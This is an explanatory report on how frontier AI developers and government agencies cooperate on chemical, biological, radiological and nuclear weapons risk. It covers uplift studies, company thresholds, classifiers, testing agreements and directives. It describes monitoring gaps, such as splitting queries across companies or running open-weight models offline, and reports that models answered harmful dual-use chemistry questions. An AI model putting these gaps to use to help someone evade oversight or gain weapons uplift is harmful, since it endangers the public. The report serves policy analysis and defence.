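# How frontier AI developers work with intelligence, counterterrorism and biodefence agencies on weapons of mass destruction

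## Who knows what about weapons of mass destruction and AI

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Before and after each release, they have to judge whether a model could help someone acquire a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. They know their models well and can watch how people use them, but they know far less about the weapons because governments keep much of that subject secret. Since 2023, agencies in the United States and Britain have begun to work with these companies. Government weapons scientists test models, and the agencies and companies share some of what they know.

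### The weapons and the pathway to one

The United Nations has had a definition of weapons of mass destruction since 1948, when its Commission for Conventional Armaments listed atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any later inventions of comparable destructive effect, according to *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city. The United Nations describes a radiological weapon as one that scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins among people, animals or plants, and the diseases may cross borders. Chemical weapons poison their victims, and their modern use began with the gas attacks of the First World War, according to UNODA's *Weapons of mass destruction*.

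The weapons pathway is the sequence of stages that a person or group would have to complete to use a weapon of mass destruction: form the intent, gather the knowledge, obtain the materials, produce the weapon and deliver it. The Security Council divided the sequence slightly differently in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which bars states from supporting non-state actors who try to "develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use" these weapons.

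An attempt fails if any one stage fails, so the danger from a model depends on where people usually get stuck and whether the model helps them there. Chatbots help most directly with knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review supported by more than 30 countries, lists instructions, troubleshooting and guidance past technical and regulatory obstacles among the things current models can supply. It also says some experts think that equipment, regulated materials and the difficulty of the procedures still hold novices back. Both may be right, and deciding how much weight each deserves depends partly on knowing why earlier groups and state programmes succeeded or failed. Scholars have written openly about a few cases, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but governments hold many of the other records.

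### Why the danger is hard to measure from outside

Uplift means how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other resources available, usually the internet. In an uplift study, researchers give one group the model and a comparison group only web access, set both the same task and compare the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early studies found little or no effect, generally too weak to distinguish from chance. Those studies had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and better models soon replaced the ones tested. A later study of models without the relevant safeguards found substantial help on tasks that stood in for steps in acquiring a biological weapon.

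Scores on fixed tests have climbed much faster. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo beat 43 percent of human experts on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories in 2023, and that the company's o3 beat 94 percent in 2025. Most of the virologists in a survey had expected no model to surpass a top team until after 2030. However, the test measures knowledge and does not cover weaponisation, according to *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) by Hersman, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI who used to direct the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

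Directly testing whether AI can help someone build a weapon of mass destruction could break national security law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. So researchers use harmless substitute tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. A specialist with access to classified records can estimate better than a company scientist how well success at these tasks predicts success with a weapon.

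Publishing findings can also create an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. A detailed account of where a model helps most, for example, could warn the public but also guide an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluators report their results in varying detail and sometimes withhold them.

The doubt has already led companies to make cautious product decisions without all the evidence. In 2025 OpenAI activated its strongest safeguards against biological and chemical misuse for two products as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the products could cause severe harm. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed the company's danger threshold.

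### What developers can see

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can read users' prompts and the model's replies, and can see how an account behaves over weeks or months. A researcher examining one suspicious question from a public forum has no comparable information. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study of biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), describes real-time monitoring for abuse and channels for reporting flagged queries. It compares this work to cybersecurity, where defenders constantly adjust to what attackers do.

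Nobody could read all this traffic, so developers use classifiers, which automatically sort conversations into concerning and benign ones. Anthropic built its classifier for nuclear topics with US government scientists and compares it to an email spam filter. The material that such systems pick out can be serious. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development.

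Developers also know what their models can do before anyone else does. They test models before release, often using versions that refuse fewer requests than the public version will. They share some of their findings with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes weaknesses in safeguards, threats to the models and dangerous capabilities, including CBRN ones, among the subjects for its members to exchange information about. A developer may also choose to brief a government agency on a new capability, but the Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that legal ambiguity about what developers may share can undermine this effort.

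There are large gaps in what AI developers can see. A company sees an account but little of the person behind it. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it can be hard to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb. If someone splits their questions among three companies, each company sees only part of the pattern. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it offline, where no developer can monitor its use.

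### What governments hold, and why they hold it tightly

Governments have threat intelligence, which is information about who is trying to cause harm, how, and with what resources. They also have knowledge of weapons design, especially of nuclear weapons, and records of their own and other countries' past weapons programmes. Police with a warrant can search a suspect's house, whereas an AI company concerned about a user's conversation can do little more than close the account or report it.

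Egan and colleagues call AI risk "a public problem in private hands", because government has the duty to protect national security while companies have the deepest technical knowledge of the models. That description is fair but incomplete, because with CBRN weapons the companies also need knowledge that only the state has. Hersman contrasts this with cyberattacks, which are common, fairly predictable and already much discussed in routine exchanges between firms and agencies. Known attempts at biological misuse are rare, so there are few public cases to learn from, which makes each secret case more valuable for learning.

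One reason for the secrecy is that some intelligence could reveal its sources or how it was collected, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges in an argument for more sharing. To receive secret information, a person needs a security clearance, which a government grants at a given level after vetting them. For the most sensitive material, an agency must also "read the person on", which means admitting them by name to one specific body of information.

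Agencies can avoid some of this with a tear line, a part of a secret report written at a lower classification so that more people may receive it. This part leaves out anything that would reveal a source. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) did something similar when it drew up warning signs of nuclear misuse at a classification level its partners at Anthropic could receive. Anthropic, in turn, had to keep its users' data confidential. The drawback of a tear line is that readers have to trust its conclusion without seeing the evidence.

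### The agencies by function

In practice, "the government" is several bodies that guard their information from one another as well as from companies. In the US, departments' roles also change quickly. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, says that the Treasury had almost no role in AI policy six months earlier and had since become one of the most active departments in that area.

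**Intelligence agencies.** The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers foreign intelligence, largely from human sources, and analyses it. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, and its AI Security Center works with companies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and sets priorities for what they collect on foreign AI. The CIA already gives leading US developers some top-secret briefings, but these are about China's AI work, according to a Washington Post story summarised in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026).

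**Counterterrorism and police.** The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates terrorism and weapons of mass destruction offences inside the United States. In Britain, the Home Office, the interior ministry, sets counterterrorism policy, while the police and the security service MI5 investigate. Of all these communities, only counterterrorism agencies and the police can act against a named suspect at home.

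**Nuclear and defence laboratories.** The NNSA, part of the US Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear arsenal and works to stop others from acquiring nuclear weapons. Its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have classified facilities and deep CBRN expertise. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency works to counter weapons of mass destruction for the Pentagon. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory studies chemical and biological threats for the Ministry of Defence.

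**Biodefence and public health bodies** track outbreaks, prepare vaccines and treatments, and know how laboratories work with dangerous organisms. In the United States they include the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, both within the health department, and in Britain the UK Health Security Agency. They might first learn of a biological attack from a cluster of patients with an unexplained illness.

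**Civilian testing institutes.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often of versions with reduced safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Security Management, *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*).

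CAISI's position is less secure than its record suggests. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Some work with outside partners has continued. Scale AI released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026; the headline misspells CAISI).

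| Who | What they hold | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Prompts, outputs, account behaviour, unreleased capabilities | Secret weapons knowledge; a view of the user's life away from the account |
| Intelligence agencies | Reports on who is seeking weapons abroad, and how | Routine sight of what people ask AI models |
| Counterterrorism and police | Case files; powers to search and arrest | Close knowledge of how models behave |
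| Nuclear and defence laboratories | Weapons design knowledge, records of past programmes, secure facilities | User data; early access to models unless a company grants it |
| Biodefence and public health bodies | Outbreak data; expertise in pathogens and treatments | Much of the intelligence on hostile groups |
| Civilian testing institutes | Test methods; early access to models by agreement | Power to compel a company to take part; weapons secrets of their own |

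Each group in the table needs information from at least one of the others. Suppose a user asks a model a string of odd questions about a pathogen. The developer has a record of the conversation. A biodefence scientist could say whether the questions make sense as vaccine research, an intelligence analyst might recognise the pattern from a group abroad, and only the police could search the user's property.

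### How contact grew, 2023 to 2026

The dates of the presidential documents and OpenAI's biodefence programme come from Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, and those of the June 2026 dispute come from Hersman. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* is the source for the first NNSA tests and the first testing agreements, and SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026) is the source for the May 2026 agreements.

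- **2023:** White House voluntary commitments by fifteen companies
- **30 October 2023:** Executive Order 14110 on AI
- **November 2023:** founding of the British institute that is now UK AISI
- **April 2024:** first NNSA tests of Anthropic's Claude
- **August 2024:** testing agreements between CAISI's predecessor and both Anthropic and OpenAI
- **24 October 2024:** National Security Memorandum 25
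- **January 2025:** repeal of Executive Order 14110
- **July 2025:** AI Action Plan
- **21 August 2025:** announcement of the nuclear classifier
- **5 May 2026:** CAISI agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI
- **29 May 2026:** OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme
- **2 June 2026:** Executive Order 14409
- **5 June 2026:** National Security Presidential Memorandum 11
- **12 to 30 June 2026:** forced withdrawal and return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5
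- **8 December 2026:** first press report of the CIA briefings

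## Deciding which questions need a government partner

A developer planning its CBRN work starts with a list of questions. Can the model rescue a failed laboratory procedure? Are its answers about weapons design correct? Who is trying to get such a weapon, and what is stopping them? Scientists without a clearance can answer some of these from published work. Others depend on design secrets, intelligence reports or the records of old weapons programmes. Sorting them before approaching an agency is useful, because work on any question that needs secret information also involves vetting, contracts and delay.

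### What is secret in each field

**Nuclear.** The physics of fission has been in textbooks since the 1940s, but governments still classify the engineering that turns it into a working weapon. In the United States this information is Restricted Data, a legal category for nuclear weapons information that is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. Even grading a model's answers about weapons design is therefore hard, because physicists who have never held a clearance often cannot tell whether an answer is right, and those who have held one may not be free to say. Intelligence agencies also hold much of what is known about smuggling attempts and the setbacks of foreign programmes.

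**Radiological.** Very little of the relevant science is secret. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources, and doctors have published detailed accounts of accidents, such as the one in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, when four people died after scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. A developer can hire a radiation safety specialist to judge most of a model's answers on the subject. Governments keep secret who has tried to obtain radioactive material and where it is poorly protected.

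**Chemical.** Chemists described the classic agents in open literature decades ago, and the Chemical Weapons Convention publicly lists the main ones. Few people outside government defence laboratories may lawfully handle them, so those laboratories have much of the practical experience. They also hold many records of what went wrong in past state programmes. Developers have published little about their chemical testing. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Two outside experts red-teamed the model on chemistry, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the tests. In red-teaming, experts try to draw dangerous help out of a model so that the developer can measure and prevent it.

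Most of the science relevant to biological weapons is public, because medicine depends on it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. A developer can therefore hire virologists who know the methods as well as any government scientist, but these virologists are much less able to judge intentions. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which concludes that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The evidence for that conclusion is mostly classified.

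Even the secret records cover only part of the biological threat. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving new actors capabilities that only state-sponsored programmes used to have. An agency's files on those programmes may contain little about a small group that works differently.

### How company thresholds raise the question

Developers have written rules for themselves that depend on some of this knowledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to produce and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human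 expertise" whose shortage now limits the development of new weapons. The policy has no matching threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons.

In its footnotes on CB-2, Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With the model, this team could do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide. The resulting weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more.

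OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels. The High level covers helping novices create known threats. The Critical level includes enabling an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector". Hersman quotes this phrase and warns that models will soon be close to such thresholds.

Anthropic's policy used to refer to governments explicitly. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026). A later version referred to expert-backed teams instead, and in May 2026 Anthropic adopted the current test, which is whether a model could replace rare specialists. The company calls that last change a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database for tracking companies' documents.

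The new wording is easier to test because a company can give hired scientists a budget, a deadline and a model, but it cannot know what a moderately resourced state programme can already do. Anthropic still assumes that scarce expertise is the main barrier to novel weapons and that its imagined teams are "realistic for real-world threat actors". If a past programme had all the experts it wanted but failed because it could not produce its weapon reliably, a model that replaced experts would have helped it less than the policy implies. Historians can check these assumptions against the few well-documented cases, and agencies with classified records can check them against more cases.

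### Where the latest models stand

Anthropic's recent models have come close enough to CB-2 for these assumptions to matter. In its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

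Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), the test report Anthropic publishes with a model, treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, also stayed below CB-2. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, but anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The main evidence, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), comes from an exercise in which experts used the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have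 finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and running analyses, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

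Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what score would have changed it, and doubts that this method would reveal a sudden advance beforehand. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model, raises a related concern about how heavily Anthropic relies on labour-intensive exercises. It recommends third-party evaluations and an independent risk assessment. Neither requires secret information, so a developer could act on much of the criticism without government help.

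OpenAI's clearest recent threshold decision is about cybersecurity. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, was its first model to reach the Critical level in that field. In biology, the precautionary safeguards that OpenAI activated in 2025 were for the High level. Progress in cybersecurity is easier to see because testers can watch whether a model breaks into a practice network, while no lawful equivalent exists for a biological weapon. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, also argues that biological capability is harder to observe and measure, and that experts had defined the relevant cyber threshold better.

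Companies already make decisions in this grey area. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic strengthened its protections against novel weapons for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 although it had judged the model to be below CB-2. The essay proposes intermediate warning levels based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. The proposal seems sensible, but someone still has to determine which bottlenecks have stopped real attackers.

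### What the uplift evidence can and cannot tell a developer

OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. The test has 322 questions, many with images. Expert virologists with internet access scored about 22 percent on average on questions chosen to match their specialities. The o3 model scored about 44 percent. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 57 percent, according to *Section 2*. If Anthropic marked its test in the same way, the best models have moved further ahead of the experts but still miss more than two in five questions.

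A high score does not mean that a beginner could use the knowledge. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, and an expert can notice when an answer is wrong, while a novice may not even know what to ask. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) put beginners in a laboratory to test directly whether they could use a model's help.

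The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. All of them received four hours of training in using chatbots. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on their own in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a virus common in gene therapy research. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

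Only four of the 77 participants with chatbots (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. More of the chatbot group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), although this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The chatbot group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

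Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that access to a chatbot made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbots may have slightly lowered the success rate, moderately raised it or had no effect, but they probably did not triple it.

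This is useful evidence against very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but only weak evidence that there was no uplift. The researchers planned the trial expecting about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the chatbot group to finish the core tasks. Completion rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the researchers caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

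Even a perfect trial would leave out part of the calculation. In simplified form, the expected number of successful attacks in a year is

N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where N is the number of serious attempts and each p is the chance of completing one stage of the weapons pathway, given success at the stages before it. Uplift studies estimate how much a model raises one or two of the p's. An increase of 1.4 times at a single stage raises the total by 40 percent, and the same increase at three stages nearly triples it. But the starting point matters just as much. If an attempt had one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, a 40 percent increase would add one chance in 25,000. If it had one chance in 20, the same increase would add one in 50. A laboratory trial cannot supply N or the starting probabilities. Estimates of those have to come from history and threat intelligence, and they will be rough.

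Real attackers also differ from the people in the trial. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a working laboratory, and the participants didn't have to obtain materials or hide from the police. But they also lacked advantages that a real attacker might have, such as a trained colleague to ask or years in which to try again.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on five cases of misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which enhances a pathogen in order to study it. Anthropic linked the cases to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls", though it did not take the cases as a sign of an imminent attack. These users were scientists, so a trial with beginners shows little about how much the model could have helped them.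 Their expertise also made their purpose harder to judge, since a state laboratory may do the same experiment for defence or for attack. A virologist reading the conversation usually could not tell which, but an agency that collects foreign intelligence might know.

### Objections to relying on government

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, doubts that tests with nuclear agencies show very much. Khlaaf told Wired in October 2025 that if a company has not trained its model on secret nuclear information, a test in which the model reveals nothing dangerous may show only that the model lacked the information. It would not show that the testers had asked all the right questions. Khlaaf thinks a safeguard based on such an inconclusive result and common nuclear knowledge would be inadequate. Khlaaf also asks whether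 largely unregulated companies should receive such sensitive data.

The same Wired article points out that the basic nuclear science is 80 years old, and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot. In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory in the United States asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources, and judged their design credible. A model that repeats what is in such sources may therefore add little. Obtaining the nuclear material is harder, and a chatbot cannot supply it.

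Classified intelligence can also be wrong. In October 2002 the US intelligence community judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. Outsiders could not examine most of the evidence at the time. A company that adjusts its safeguards because of a classified briefing runs a similar risk, especially if only two or three employees are allowed to hear the briefing and they cannot discuss it with colleagues.

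Khlaaf is right that a negative test result describes one model and one set of questions, and testers should report it that way. The test can still be useful. A model might combine scattered public facts into something a government would classify, even though nobody trained it on secrets, and only a person who knows the secret could recognise it. The developer also learns something when cleared experts find nothing, because it could not have marked the answers without them.

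The North Korean case gives the sceptics only limited support. North Korea started up its main plutonium-producing reactor in 1986 and tested its first weapon 20 years later, which shows that a determined government can manage without AI. It does not show how much time a model would save the next government, or what a smaller group could do. Livermore's physicists had doctorates and years to work, and they never had to build anything. The objection does show that the main barrier to a nuclear weapon is physical. A developer should therefore be suspicious of any claim that a chatbot's nuclear answers have by themselves brought a terrorist group close to a bomb.

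In biology the sceptics have a weaker case, because attackers do not need anything as rare as weapons-grade uranium and skill is a larger part of the difficulty. Security professionals also seem to see biology as the priority. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70 percent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of a biological weapon or will within two to three years. Respondents worried most about biology that could cause a pandemic, ahead of chemical attacks. But a survey of opinion cannot establish how large the risk is, and the respondents may all have relied on the same few studies.

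The best protection against faulty intelligence is to ask an agency narrow questions and find out how confident it is in its answers. Hersman argues that companies need threat intelligence to ground theoretical risks in real-world data. That is a good reason to consult an agency about real adversaries, but it does not oblige a company to defer to the agency on everything else. If a briefing conflicts with published evidence, the company should ask what kind of information the briefing is based on and keep its safeguards in place while it waits for an answer.

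### When outside experts are enough

A developer can rely on outside experts if both of these conditions hold:

- A scientist without a clearance could recognise the correct answer.
- The answer does not depend on who the attacker is or what a secret programme learned.

If either fails, the question needs a government partner, provided the answer could change what the developer does. If the developer would block the same requests whatever the agency told it, it doesn't need to ask.

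| Question | Who can answer it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model correct mistakes in ordinary virology procedures? | Hired virologists | The methods are public |
| Does the model help beginners in a laboratory? | An independent research group | Harmless tasks can stand in for dangerous ones |
| Does the model describe the effects of radiation correctly? | A radiation safety specialist | Doctors have published the relevant cases |
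| Is an answer about nuclear weapons design correct? | A nuclear weapons laboratory | Marking the answer may require Restricted Data |
| Why did a past chemical weapons programme fail? | Historians if the records are open, otherwise a defence laboratory | The details may still be classified |
| Do the teams imagined in CB-2 resemble real ones? | An intelligence agency | The answer depends on who is trying now |

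Many questions need a government partner only in part, and the developer can split them. When a developer is deciding whether a new model has reached CB-2, for example, hired scientists can run the exercise, mark the results and publish most of them. The developer then needs an agency to say whether the team it assumed is realistic and whether a lack of expertise is what stops such teams. A short answer at a low level of classification might be enough. If the agency replied that real groups usually fail at production, the developer could hire people with production experience and repeat the exercise with them.

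## Choosing the agency and making the agreement

Once a developer knows which of its questions need a government partner, it must choose an agency to ask. The choice affects how good the answers are, who sees the company's unreleased models and who may talk about the results.

### What speaks for each kind of agency

For most developers, a civilian testing institute such as CAISI or UK AISI is the natural place to start. Its staff test AI models every day, so a company does not have to explain why a version without safeguards behaves differently from the public one. Much of their work is unclassified, so the company's engineers can read the findings and act on them. An institute also has no weapons, spies or criminal cases of its own, so it has less reason than other agencies to use a model for anything except testing. But it has few weapons secrets and must borrow people who know them.

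A weapons agency already employs those people. NNSA scientists can assess a model's answers about nuclear design, and they have secure buildings where they can run it alongside classified material. Their laboratories also have expertise outside nuclear physics. In July 2024, Los Alamos announced a project with OpenAI to study how models could help people do biological laboratory work. The disadvantage is that the agency's findings may be so highly classified that only a handful of the developer's employees can hear them.

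Intelligence agencies are the right partners for learning who is trying to get a weapon, what they lack and whether they have started to use AI. They are less suitable for testing models, because they have their own uses for AI and may prefer to keep any weakness they find secret. This conflict of interest is greatest in cybersecurity, because the NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. It is smaller for biological weapons, because no American agency gains if a model helps a terrorist grow a pathogen. Even so, foreign customers may object when they learn that an intelligence agency had early access to the model they use.

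A developer can also work with several agencies, either through separate agreements or through an institute that brings in experts from other departments. Through an institute, the company provides the model once under a shared agreement, and a virologist, a nuclear physicist and an intelligence analyst can each test it. But more people then have access to an unreleased model, and results may reach an agency that the company would not have chosen. Separate agreements limit each exchange to one agency, but the company must then combine the findings itself, sometimes without permission to tell one agency what another said.

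The best arrangement for most developers is probably a main agreement with a civilian institute, a narrow agreement with a weapons laboratory on nuclear questions, and a named contact in an intelligence agency. This works only if the institute is stable, and the US government has already renamed its institute twice and rewritten its instructions.

### What CAISI's agreements provide

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement science agency. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute and told it to focus on demonstrable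 risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also made it industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

CAISI then renegotiated the two agreements to match its new instructions. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, because a refusal shows that the safeguard worked but not what knowledge the model contains. Experts from other departments may take part in the testing, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments.

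By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. NIST's announcement does not break the figure down by subject or company, or mention whether any result led a developer to change a model. The number is good evidence that companies grant access, but weak evidence about how thoroughly CAISI has examined CBRN risks, since a developer could supply many models for cybersecurity tests and very few for chemistry.

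The agreements are voluntary, and so are any improvements a company makes after CAISI finds a fault. Companies still have strong reasons to sign. They get expert testing that they could not buy elsewhere, and according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the leading developers see partnership as a way to avoid "more draconian steps" by the government. A few weeks after that report, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than a fortnight, so companies negotiate under pressure even though they have no legal duty to sign.

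CAISI has a different kind of agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for models. It is a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard American contract that lets a federal laboratory and a private partner share staff and facilities. FedScoop reports that the two sides announced it in February 2025 and that the government chose chemistry as the first subject. The resulting test, DualChem, has 600 questions about realistic chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them in advance. It tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had potentially harmful uses.

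DualChem appeared in October 2026, 20 months after the announcement, and developers replaced their best models several times in between. A company that wants a test ready for its next model should therefore ask whether the agency can adapt an existing one.

CAISI gets much of its weapons expertise from other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The Commerce Department set up the taskforce in November 2024 with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments, including the NSA and several national laboratories. It outlasted the change of president two months later. In May 2026 NIST described it as an active group whose experts regularly gave feedback on evaluations.

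TRAINS may no longer work in the same way. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Because the taskforce's members work for other departments, it could stop operating without an announcement if those departments stopped sending people. A developer should therefore ask which agencies will send experts to its own test, rather than assume that TRAINS will provide them.

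### What the presidential directives say about CBRN testing

For about 19 months American agencies had orders from the president on who should test AI models for which weapons. President Biden gave those orders on 24 October 2024 in National Security Memorandum 25:

- **The AI Safety Institute**, now CAISI, was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release, including for biological and chemical weapons. It was to seek to test at least two frontier models within 180 days.
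- **The Energy Department**, mainly through the NNSA, was to lead on nuclear and radiological risks and build the means to run classified tests. Once these were in place, it was to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.
- **The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute** were to plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks, in consultation with the defence and health departments. The Energy Department was also to run a pilot project.
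- **The NSA** was to develop classified tests of models' ability to assist cyberattacks.

President Trump's first directive on the subject in 2026 was narrower. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, orders agencies to create a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners (organisations chosen for early access).

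Under the order's wording, the government gets access to the model before trusted partners do, which may be well before the public gets it. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) instead describes the 30 days as a review before public release. The order also rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence.

Nothing in the order concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The NSA could still ask a covered model about pathogens if the developer agreed. But a model that was very good at biology and mediocre at hacking would not meet the definition of a covered model, so its developer would have no reason under the order to submit it.

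Critics also object to how the order distributes power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes, and that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic, Londoño, who fears that the government could "weaponize" this discretion against companies it is quarrelling with. Both objections would apply to biology if officials copied the arrangement there. Secrecy is easier to justify for a biological benchmark, because the questions themselves could guide an attacker, but officials should respond by giving cleared outsiders a role rather than excluding outsiders altogether.

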